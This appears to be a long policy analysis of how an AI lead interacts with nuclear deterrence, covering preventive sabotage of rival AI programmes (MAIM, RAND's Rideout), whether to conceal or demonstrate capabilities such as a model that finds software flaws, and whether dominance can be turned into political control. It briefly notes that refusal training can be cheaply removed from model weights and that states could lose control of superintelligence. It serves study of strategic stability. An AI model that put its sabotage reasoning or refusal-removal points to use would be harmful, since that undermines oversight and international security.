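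The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, also thinks that a decisive lead in finding hidden weapons may be short-lived and hard to recognise. A government might not know it had such a lead until the other side had taken it away.

### What nuclear weapons don't prevent

Nuclear deterrence mainly protects a state's survival and most important interests. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and an AI leader with strong conventional forces could threaten them more easily. Some have nuclear-armed allies, but a state's promise to risk its own cities for an ally is harder to believe than its threat to defend itself. In July 2025 France and Britain declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces against extreme threats to Europe, partly because European governments had become less sure of American protection.

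A state without nuclear weapons can also be very hard to defeat, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Weisiger uses such cases to argue that even a state with a reliable nuclear monopoly might not win everyday international disputes.

Two nuclear-armed states can also fight each other without using their nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. Both governments deliberately kept the fighting conventional, but Kristensen and Korda think the clash increased the future risk of rapid escalation. An AI lead could help a state in such a war if both sides believed that the fighting would stay limited.

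The leader could also use trade restrictions, hacking or propaganda. Winter-Levy says such methods have a very mixed record against nuclear-armed states on issues those states care about. They may work better on smaller matters, or when the leader is willing to wait. A state that falls further behind each year might give up one market, one disputed island or one ally at a time, because no single loss seems worth a nuclear war.

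The terms of a treaty could weaken a lagging state in the same way. Pimpale expects the leader to demand more than the present balance of power would justify, since the leader could get better terms by waiting. The lagging state might offer minerals or access to its markets, or accept a smaller share of resources in space. Giving up claims in space might seem a minor concession today, but if space industry became important, it could leave the state permanently weaker in the world, even though nuclear weapons would still protect its territory.

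### Whether nuclear threats win concessions

Using nuclear weapons to win concessions is harder than using them to deter an attack. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. They found that threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states.

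*Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) argues that nuclear weapons are badly suited to forcing other states to make concessions. A state that wants a piece of territory gains little by destroying it, and a nuclear attack over a minor dispute would bring worldwide condemnation and possibly retaliation. The target therefore has good reason to doubt the threat. A threat to retaliate against an invasion is much easier to believe.

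Other political scientists have reached different conclusions. Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to get what it wanted. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that nuclear-armed states tended to do better in crises against opponents without nuclear weapons.

These studies partly disagree because they count different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann look at demands backed by threats, so they may miss cases where a weaker state gave way before being threatened. Kroenig looks at who prevailed in a crisis, but his sample is small, and states with more warheads often had other advantages too. When the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962, for example, the United States had far more nuclear weapons, but it also had much stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean and had secretly agreed to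 remove its own missiles from Turkey.

None of this research covers a state that could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons and intercept any missiles that survived. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is an imperfect guide, since the United States had few bombs for most of that time. Pimpale expects a state with this ability to have enormous leverage, because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. That seems plausible for threats against a rival's most important interests, but the rival could still doubt that the state would start a nuclear war over lesser matters.

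### Danger before a deterrent is lost

A government may act because it fears losing its nuclear deterrent, even while the deterrent still works. If China's leaders believed that American AI would soon be able to find their submarines and launchers, they would have reason to respond years before the United States could launch a disarming strike. They might try to sabotage American AI projects, or even prefer a confrontation now to a later one in which they were defenceless.

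Less drastic responses could also be dangerous. A state could keep more missiles ready to fire, move its launchers around more often or let lower-ranking officers order a launch if they lost contact with the capital. Each would make a successful first strike harder but also increase the risk of an accident or an unauthorised launch.

Launch on warning leaves very little time to correct a mistake. The Pentagon says China's satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Past warning systems have produced serious false alarms. Pimpale recounts that in 1980 President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser was about to wake him with news of a large Soviet attack when he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American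 missiles.

Missiles with several warheads add to the pressure to fire first. Kristensen and Korda note that one such missile could destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. In a crisis, a leader who expected to lose those missiles might fire them before they were destroyed.

Governments also have less information to calm such fears. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, required the two countries to exchange data on their forces, but it expired in February 2026 without a replacement. No comparable exchange exists for AI, and a state can't prove that it doesn't have a secret program for finding submarines.

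Uncertainty doesn't always make war more likely. The Modern War Institute points out that it could encourage arms races and aggressive spying but also discourage a first strike, because an attacker would be less sure of finding all its opponent's nuclear forces. A planned defence can start an arms race even if it never works. Pimpale notes that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its stock of warheads in the 1980s in response to American plans for missile defence. The United States never built the large system it had planned.

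## Disabling or delaying rival AI programs

A state whose AI is only a few months ahead could try to lengthen its lead by slowing its rivals. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller calls this a preventive attack if it involves armed force or related methods, such as cyberattacks. He thinks such an attack could tempt a state that has AGI and wants to keep its advantage, or one that fears losing the race.

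### Four ways to slow a rival

A leader could deny its rival the inputs AI needs, secretly sabotage its projects, attack them openly, or demand that it stop. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The other delays in the table are rough guesses.

| Method | Target | Likely delay | Visibility | Reversibility | Risk of retaliation |
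| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denying inputs | Chips, chipmaking machines, overseas computing | Months or years | Mostly public | The leader can lift restrictions, but the rival may have replaced its suppliers | Mainly economic |
| Covert sabotage | Models, data centres, suppliers | Days to months each time | Hidden at first | The rival can usually repair the damage | Low if nobody can trace it |
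| Open attack | Data centres, power supply, chip factories | Months or years | Obvious | The rival can rebuild, but slowly | Very high, including war |
| Coercive demand | The rival government's decisions | As long as the rival complies | Public or private | The rival can start again, perhaps secretly | Depends on the threat |

The United States already denies China some inputs to AI through its chip controls. Denying inputs works slowly because the rival keeps the chips it already has. It also gives the rival a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and that industry would remain even if the leader lifted the controls.

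Sabotage could take effect sooner, but Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide or deny may achieve less. AI developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so an interrupted run may lose only the work done since the last copy. To delay a rival by a year, a saboteur would probably have to carry out a much more noticeable attack, or many small ones without being caught.

An open attack on a great power's AI industry would be extremely dangerous. No state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, and crippling so large an industry would take more than a few precise strikes. Mueller thinks American and Chinese nuclear weapons discourage attacks on that scale, but that more limited attacks could fall below the threshold at which either country would consider a nuclear response. Nobody knows in advance exactly where that threshold is.

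Demanding that a rival government shut down its data centres takes the least effort, if it works. But complying weakens the rival, and the leader could then demand something else. The rival therefore has to trust the leader's promise to make no further demands.

### How analysts estimate a delay

To estimate how long an attack delayed a programme, analysts have to guess when the programme would have succeeded without it. Two attacks on nuclear programmes show how much these estimates can differ.

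In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel said Iraq meant to use it to make nuclear bombs. Supporters of the attack point out that Iraq had no such bomb when it fought the Gulf War ten years later. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that inspectors and French technicians would probably have noticed an attempt.

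The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had to take a slower technical route, but it put far more effort into getting a bomb and was close to being able to build one by 1991. If she is right, the attack may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

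There is a similar dispute about how far Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, set Iran back. Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. The New York Times reported in 2012 that internal American government estimates of the delay ranged from 18 months to two years. The analyst Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that any setback was small because the plant had continued to increase its output of enriched uranium. About half the installed centrifuges had not been enriching uranium, so the number of broken machines is a poor guide to lost production.

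Delays to AI would be at least as hard to estimate. A company that lost a tenth of its computing power could move chips from serving customers to research, so its next model might not be late at all. Its researchers would also keep what they had learned. An attack could turn a commercial effort into a government emergency programme, much as the attack on Osirak turned Iraq's nuclear ambitions into one.

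### What a 12-month delay is worth

In July 2026 Representative Michael McCaul said China was "three to five months" behind the United States in AI, according to Defense One (2026). Suppose a leader is four months ahead, wants a missile defence system that takes 36 months to build, and delays its rival's AI by 12 months. The table counts from the month the leader gets the necessary model. All the numbers except the four-month lead are invented.

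| Case | Rival has an equal model | Leader's system is ready | Rival's system or counter is ready | Leader's time alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sabotage, rival also needs 36 months | Month 4 | Month 36 | Month 40 | 4 months |
| 12-month delay | Month 16 | Month 36 | Month 52 | 16 months |
| 12-month delay, but rival builds in 24 months | Month 16 | Month 36 | Month 40 | 4 months |
| 12-month delay, but retaliation costs the leader 12 months | Month 16 | Month 48 | Month 52 | 4 months |
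| 12-month delay, but rival finds a counter that takes 12 months | Month 16 | Month 36 | Month 28 | None |

In the second row, the sabotage gives the leader an extra year alone with its new system. Even so, the rival has equally good AI for 20 months before the leader's system is ready. To prevent that, the leader would have to delay the rival by 32 months instead of 12. It could try to sabotage the rival again, but the rival would be expecting it. The rival could also build factories and train crews while it repaired its AI programme.

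Sabotage would be more useful if the leader could convert its lead into power quickly. If the leader needed only four months to prepare a hacking campaign, a 12-month delay would let it finish a year before the rival had an equal model. A year is probably too short for the larger changes that would make a lead decisive. Mueller assumes that major economies and militaries would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely.

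### The commitment problem

A leading state may intend to leave its rival alone but be unable to convince the rival that it will still do so once it is much stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war particularly plausible if states can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate one another.

Suppose two equally strong states dispute things worth 100 points in total. Each could expect to win 50 points in a war today but would suffer damage worth 10, leaving it with 40. Once the state that leads in AI has better systems, it will be able to take 80 points and leave its rival 20. Both would do better than in a war if they agreed now to give the rival 45 points permanently and the leader 55. But the leader could break this agreement later. If the rival expects that, it does better by fighting now for 40 points than by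 waiting for 20.

Nuclear weapons can change this result by making war more destructive. If war took 40 points from each side instead of 10, the rival would get only 10 points by fighting and would rather wait for 20. But suppose the rival then discovers that the leader plans to sabotage its AI programme, which would leave the rival with only 5 points. Fighting would again be its better choice, so the leader's plan would provoke an attack.

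The rival also has less drastic options than war, such as sabotaging the leader's data centres. Mueller notes that if an attack has very little downside for the attacker, even a tiny chance of success may be reason enough to try it. The leader could threaten to damage the rival's AI projects in return, but a state that is behind in AI might gladly accept losing its own projects if the leader lost its projects too.

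These decisions depend on what governments believe about AI, whether or not they are right. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon agrees with Winter-Levy and Lalwani that nuclear deterrence would survive. A government that shared this view would have less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival. China's leaders might also let American companies do the expensive research, steal the results and try to put them to better use. Attacking the American projects would then hurt China too.

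*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise that tested how people might respond to a rival's AI programme. Participants advised the US president. In the scenario, American intelligence reported that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Later in the scenario, an American company said it had reached AGI and asked for government support.

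Participants given the same reports recommended very different actions because they disagreed about what AGI would bring. Those who expected a lasting advantage for whoever built AGI first favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about AI safety were more willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with China. The exercise can't be used to predict what a real president would do.

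### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed deterrence through the threat of sabotage. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. Each state would hesitate to seek sole dominance through AI because its rivals would sabotage the attempt.

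Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival, because the rival could use it to dominate them or could lose control of it. They argue that states would therefore interfere before it was finished, first with covert operations to spoil training runs and then, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. They think the world is already approaching this situation and that governments should make it more stable.

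To do that, governments would agree on a series of increasingly severe responses, discuss which kinds of AI development would provoke them, and let others check what they were doing. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that could look like a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM is meant to give states some years to move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify. It would accompany efforts to keep dangerous AI from spreading and to stay competitive.

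MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state acts before its rival's AI is ready, rather than threatening to retaliate after an attack. Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful, because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

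### Objections and replies

Wildeford, a critic of MAIM, points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone knows what a nuclear attack is. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, none of which would be an obvious moment to attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* also concludes that the current proposal doesn't meet the established conditions for stable deterrence.

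Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, which is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human help. They also think deterrence can work without precise limits. The United States has never said exactly how much damage a cyberattack would have to do to provoke a nuclear response, and no state has taken down the US power grid. But power cuts are easy to notice, while AI could take over research inside a company so gradually that two governments could disagree in good faith about whether the company had crossed the line.

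A state might miss a rival's AI breakthrough, or mistake normal work for a threat and attack unnecessarily, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. David Abecassis argues that AI could improve itself to superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years, and that security at most AI companies is so poor that spies can already get in. They want governments to add checks such as data centre inspections. If the process turned out to be too fast, states could agree on an earlier red line. This answer is reasonable if governments allow inspections, but the states most afraid of each other would be the least willing to allow them.

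Mazarr also doubts that either superpower could carry out the threat, arguing that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. Protecting everything would take time and slow a state's own progress.

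Both claims can be true, because stopping one large training run requires far fewer successful attacks than disabling a whole industry. Dispersed computing would still help a rival recover. Attacking the data centres would achieve much less once the rival had finished a model and copied it elsewhere. A state that wanted to stop a particular model would therefore feel pressure to act early, when its intelligence about the rival's program was least certain.

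Mazarr worries mainly about escalation, because each side would watch the other with near paranoia and a misunderstanding could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from racing to superintelligence, and that states would be even more likely to attack without agreed limits and ways to communicate. Rules for sabotage could prevent some mistakes, but they could also make governments see sabotage as normal and prepare for it more seriously, which would make misreading a rival's progress more dangerous.

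A threat to sabotage an AI programme may not deter a government from starting one. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in a 2025 RAND commentary that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may decide to risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make the state spend money on protection and might push it towards less dangerous methods. Those effects are useful, but much weaker than preventing a bid for dominance.

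### RAND's AGI Rideout strategy

Some RAND researchers would rather make preventive attacks pointless than threaten them. In nuclear strategy, a state rides out an attack if enough of its forces survive to respond. Frelinger and Mueller (April 2026) apply Cold War ideas to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. The United States would aim to avoid disaster however the AI race went and to keep as many choices open as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

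A resilient AI industry can do important work in several places and replace what it loses, so a rival gains less by attacking it. Countermeasures help if the rival gets better AI first. In the 36-month example, a trailing state that could prepare a counter in 12 months would have it before the leader's system was ready, even after losing a year to sabotage. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a country's competitive AI strategy.

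Mazarr proposes a related plan, Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while spying on them closely and investing enough to avoid falling far behind. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises, so his plan depends mainly on resilience.

Defenders have to pay for resilience in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. Mueller warns that an attacker can target whatever a defender has left unprotected, and that private companies may resist paying for duplicate facilities. Rideout also offers less protection if an intelligence explosion gives one state weapons that nobody else can counter in time. But when a lead is a few months and converting it into power takes years, countermeasures have a good chance of being ready.

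Rideout also conflicts with MAIM, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want AI projects to remain somewhat vulnerable so that each state knows it could stop the other's bid for dominance. Mueller thinks most resilience measures don't threaten other states, because spare data centres and better security add little offensive power. But if China believed the United States was about to build superintelligence, it might see the same measures as preparation for a bid it could no longer stop.

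## Revealing or concealing the lead

A rival's response to an AI lead depends on what the rival knows about it. If the leader reveals a new capability, it may win concessions, but its rivals can start to copy the capability, prepare a counter or even plan a preventive attack. Keeping the capability secret saves the advantage for a war, but the leader can't use it to deter or threaten anyone.

The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long call a capability clandestine if rivals could make it nearly useless once they knew about it. An attack that relies on a software flaw stops working once the enemy fixes the flaw, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has seen it. But a capability can't deter rivals who don't know about it, which *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates with the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine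 that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but an American general attacks before the Soviets have announced it. A government could claim to have a secret capability without proving it, but its rivals might think it was bluffing.

### When states reveal secret capabilities

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that revealing a clandestine capability can benefit a state in a long peacetime competition. The decision depends mainly on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and how quickly the rival could respond.

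| | Rival can counter it quickly | Rival would need years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State has no substitute | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| State has substitutes | Depends on the case | Reveal |

In the 1960s, the US Navy hid its ability to track Soviet missile submarines. It had few other ways to get such good warning of a major war, and it expected the Soviets to fix the problem easily if they learned of it. A spy ring led by John Walker, who worked for the navy, told the Soviets. They built longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay close to home. By the 1980s, American officials had recovered some of their ability to track the submarines, and they believed the Soviets would struggle to build quieter ones even if they knew about the tracking. Admirals then discussed the tracking openly in Congress to convince Moscow that it couldn't keep up.

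In International Security's podcast interview *Concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities* (2021), Long explains that disclosing a capability is less useful in a crisis. A rival might back down over a piece of territory, fix the weaknesses this revealed, and raise the dispute again two years later. The discloser therefore needs a concession that the rival can't easily take back.

Revealing a capability influences a rival only if the rival cares about it. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) suggests considering how important the rival thinks the capability is, how its bureaucracy would react, how much a counter would cost it, and how soon the discloser could take the next step. The last factor could favour an AI leader, which loses less by revealing a model if it will have a better one in three months.

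### What a demonstration would give away

An AI leader might have several things to reveal, and each would need a different kind of proof.

| Asset | Convincing demonstration | What the rival would learn | Rival's likely response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General model | Neutral testers give it new tasks | That such a model is possible, and perhaps answers it can use for training | Speed up its own research |
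| Stock of software flaws | The leader breaks into a system the rival chose | The flaw used, and where to look for similar ones | Install fixes |
| Intelligence source | The leader quotes a private conversation | Which person or network to suspect | Change ciphers or find the spy |
| New weapon | The leader fires it while the rival watches | Its rough range, speed and effect | Build a counter or a copy |

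The theory suggests hiding most intelligence sources, as Britain did with Enigma, because they are often irreplaceable and easy for an adversary to shut off. In 1983, however, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. This case was an exception because American intelligence had other sources and the Soviet air defence forces would have found it hard to change their procedures.

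A rival can easily fix a single software flaw once it is revealed, but a state that knows of thousands can reveal a few and still use the rest. The danger is that the rival responds by checking all its software with AI. A new weapon is usually safer to reveal because the rival may need to build a factory to produce a counter. The risk of revealing a general model falls between the two. The rival can't match it quickly, but the leader may have only one such model, and a demonstration could bring the rival's AI programme more money and people.

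### Weighing concessions against lost months

In an example with invented numbers, the leader wants a rival to give up a disputed island worth 50 points, and demonstrating the capability has a 40% chance of achieving this. The expected gain is 20 points. Each month in which only the leader has the capability is worth four points, so the demonstration is worthwhile if it shortens the lead by less than five months.

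| Case | Expected gain | Months lost | Cost | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software flaws that would have lasted ten months but now last one | 20 | 9 | 36 | −16 |
| New drone, which the rival now counters three months sooner | 20 | 3 | 12 | +8 |
| Same drone, but the rival later retakes the island, halving the gain | 10 | 3 | 12 | −2 |
| Software flaws that the rival would have fixed in two months anyway | 20 | 2 | 8 | +12 |

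Even a small risk of war can change whether revealing the drone is worthwhile. If revealing it added a 2% chance of a preventive attack in which the leader would lose 500 points, the expected loss would be ten points and the second row would fall from +8 to −2.

The last row suggests that a leader should reveal a capability shortly before losing its lead. But a rival that expected to catch up in two months could stall. If the demonstration's chance of success fell below 16%, the demonstration would no longer be worth even those two months.

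### Stealth aircraft

The United States revealed that it had stealth aircraft, which radar can hardly detect, while hiding how they worked. It had little choice about revealing that they existed, because the American press had reported on the research in 1975 and more leaks followed in August 1980. On 22 August, Harold Brown, the defense secretary, announced that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defenses could not successfully intercept.

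Brown said he would have preferred to keep the secret longer, according to the transcript in Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980). His deputy for research, William Perry, said the Pentagon would still protect the techniques, how well each one worked, the features of particular aircraft, the budgets and the schedules. The announcement came during an election campaign in which Ronald Reagan was accusing President Carter of weakness on defence. Reagan's adviser William Van Cleave said the announcement had essentially compromised the programme's chances of success, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Stealth' plane*.

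Van Cleave was too pessimistic. The F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, became operational in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not unveil it until November 1988. American intelligence estimated in 1985 that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least another decade. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. The United States may have helped delay Soviet countermeasures by feeding Soviet spies false technical details.

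The benefits of the disclosure are harder to establish. After the United States deployed the F-117, the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8% a year, which left less money for other weapons. But it had already spent heavily on air defence for decades, and it may have been reacting to other aircraft or to later leaks.

Keeping the details secret had drawbacks too. Mahnken reports that secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15% to the cost of the B-2 stealth bomber. In 1986 the United States considered using the F-117 against Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger didn't want to reveal it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that forces may use a secret weapon badly if they can't practise with it under realistic conditions. In the 1860s France kept an early machine gun so secret that its army had little chance to learn how best to use it.

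A government can also be tempted to exaggerate. In a 1984 missile defence test, American officials made the target easier for the interceptor's sensors to find, then presented the hit as a success. They had earlier planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close but missed. The Pentagon ended the deception programme partly because discovery would have damaged its reputation for advanced technology. An AI leader that exaggerated a model's abilities would run the same risk, and rivals might then doubt its later, true claims.

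### What rivals can see anyway

A leader can't hide everything, even if it says nothing. Mahnken notes that commercial satellites, phone cameras and hobbyists have made military secrets harder to keep. A large data centre needs buildings, power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Rivals can use the photographs to estimate the centre's computing power, but not to tell how good the leader's models are or whether the centre mostly serves customers.

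Job advertisements may show that a company has started working on drone control, for example. A lack of publications can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

Products reveal more because rivals can test them. A released model shows the minimum its developer can do, and past releases give some idea of how far ahead its unreleased models might be. Unusual performance is another sign, such as a company starting to finish year-long software projects in weeks, or a government suddenly fixing thousands of flaws in its networks.

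None of these signs proves much alone, but analysts can combine them. Soviet analysts learned a lot about stealth just by reading. The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* describes a 1988 CIA memo which found that 40% of the references to Western press reports in Soviet writing on stealth were to the work of one journalist, Bill Sweetman.

Partial leaks can be worse for the leader than either secrecy or disclosure. A rival that sees huge data centres and no published results may fear the worst and prepare for it, while the leader gets no concessions.

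### Announcing a model without releasing it

AI companies have announced models while restricting who can use them. News of Anthropic's Mythos leaked in March 2026, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Powers Project Glasswing Cybersecurity Consortium* (2026). On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. Anthropic gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before similar models spread.

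Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small set of companies. Restrictions on the strongest models have continued. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this later version is available only to vetted security professionals and life scientists.

Anthropic still had to convince people of Mythos Preview's abilities without revealing the flaws it had found. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the previous model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. But more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unfixed, so the researchers could describe very few of them.

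For some of the other flaws, the researchers published a hash, a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but once the researchers publish the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that they had already written it in April. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, and admitted that some of their claims would be difficult to verify until then.

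A state could adapt this method to threaten a rival by publishing hashes of 1,000 flaws in the rival's software, then revealing ten that the rival picks at random. If all ten were real, the rival could be about 95% confident that at least 74% of the full list was real, but it would know how to fix only those ten. The rival would probably then search for the rest with its own AI, so the threat might not last long.

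Competitors also learned from Anthropic's announcement that they could expect similar hacking ability from better general models. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had not explicitly trained Mythos to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating, some of whom pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Restricting access to a model doesn't stop another company from developing one as good.

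### Promising not to use the advantage

Revealing a large lead can also make the commitment problem worse. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince rivals that it won't use its lead to destroy or subjugate them. They call it "trampling" when the United States uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They aren't sure such an advantage is possible, but rivals might still go to war to prevent it.

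American promises would be hard to believe for two reasons. First, advanced AI could make the United States so powerful that it no longer cared about things that restrain it today, such as its reputation or lost trade. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Second, a government's aims can change, either because new people take office or because power changes those already there, which is known as the type shift problem.

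Spending money to show goodwill wouldn't solve these problems, because a peaceful government and an aggressive one would both pay to prevent an attack while they built their AI, and the aggressive one would have more to gain by waiting. A penalty for breaking a promise not to attack would be more convincing. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But a penalty large enough to matter might be politically impossible, and a very powerful United States might take the chips back by force.

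Patell and Guest also discuss making trampling technically impossible by using AI that refuses to help or weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the model file can cheaply remove the refusals. Rivals would also have to know that the United States had no secret models, which could require tracking its computing power. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives rivals another reason for doubt, because the government dropped a leading supplier rather than accept two limits that were much narrower.

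More ordinary measures include regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more say over the use of force. Patell and Guest think several together might be enough. But a 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a first strike carried out by AI might not meet either condition.

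The United States can demonstrate restraint more easily if rivals are unsure how strong it will become. Suppose a rival will attack only if it thinks the chance of trampling is above 20%. It puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 50%, the chance that the United States would then get it at 60%, and the chance that the United States would use it for trampling at 80%. Multiplying these gives 24%, so the rival attacks. If American promises lower the last figure to 60%, the product falls to 18% and the rival holds back.

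But if the United States proves that it already has a decisive advantage, the first two figures rise to 100%. Even with the same promises, the rival then estimates a 60% chance of trampling, three times the threshold at which it would attack.

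## From military superiority to political control

Rivals fear that a state with a decisive AI lead would subjugate them, but subjugating a country takes much more than defeating its army. The United States was overwhelmingly more powerful than Iraq from 1991 to 2011, and it used that power for four purposes with very different results.

In 1991 an American-led coalition defeated the Iraqi army in six weeks. The United States then wanted Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. This took years of inspections, sanctions and bombing, and American intelligence still didn't realise that Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991. In 2003 American forces toppled Saddam Hussein's government in three weeks. They then had to govern the country, and soon faced an insurgency and a civil war.

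| Aim | Information | Presence | Cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defeat an army | Where its forces are | Forces in the battle area until the fighting ends | Little from the enemy |
| Extract a concession | What the government values and whether it is complying | A threat that lasts as long as the concession | The government's |
| Replace a government | Who holds power and who could take over | Troops in the capital and other centres | New leaders, officials and police |
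| Rule a population | Who is doing what in every town | Security forces and administrators everywhere, for years | Most people's, or at least their obedience |

A state can sometimes get a concession without fighting, so the aims don't always come in this order. But political control requires a population to keep paying taxes, obeying courts and running the power stations, whereas military victory only requires the opposing army to stop fighting.

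### Why stronger states lose small wars

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) attributes such failures to unequal stakes. France controlled Indochina for more than 60 years with a locally based army of only 15,000, but lost to Vietnamese nationalists in 1954 despite having nearly 200,000 troops there. The Vietnamese could not invade France, so the war was limited for the French but total for people under French occupation.

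A limited war has to compete for money and soldiers with everything else a government's citizens want. If casualties and costs keep rising with no end in sight, the government may withdraw even though its army is undefeated. Guerrillas can therefore win just by surviving. An occupier that spreads its troops out leaves small units open to attack, while one that concentrates them leaves other areas unguarded. Sending more troops helps with both problems but takes more money and soldiers from home.

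Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, objects that strong states often fight as if their survival were at stake, and that unequal stakes don't explain why some wars between strong and weak sides end quickly. He looks at how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct approach targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one targets its will to fight, through guerrilla warfare by the weaker side or "barbarism" (mostly attacks on civilians) by the stronger. If both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the stronger side's power and it should win quickly. If their approaches differ, the weaker side can avoid that power and prolong the war.

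He tested this on wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other, even after he halved the stronger side's power to allow for its other commitments. He measured power as population multiplied by armed forces. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won 76% of the wars, which lasted 2.7 years on average. When they used opposite approaches, the weaker side won 63%, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side.

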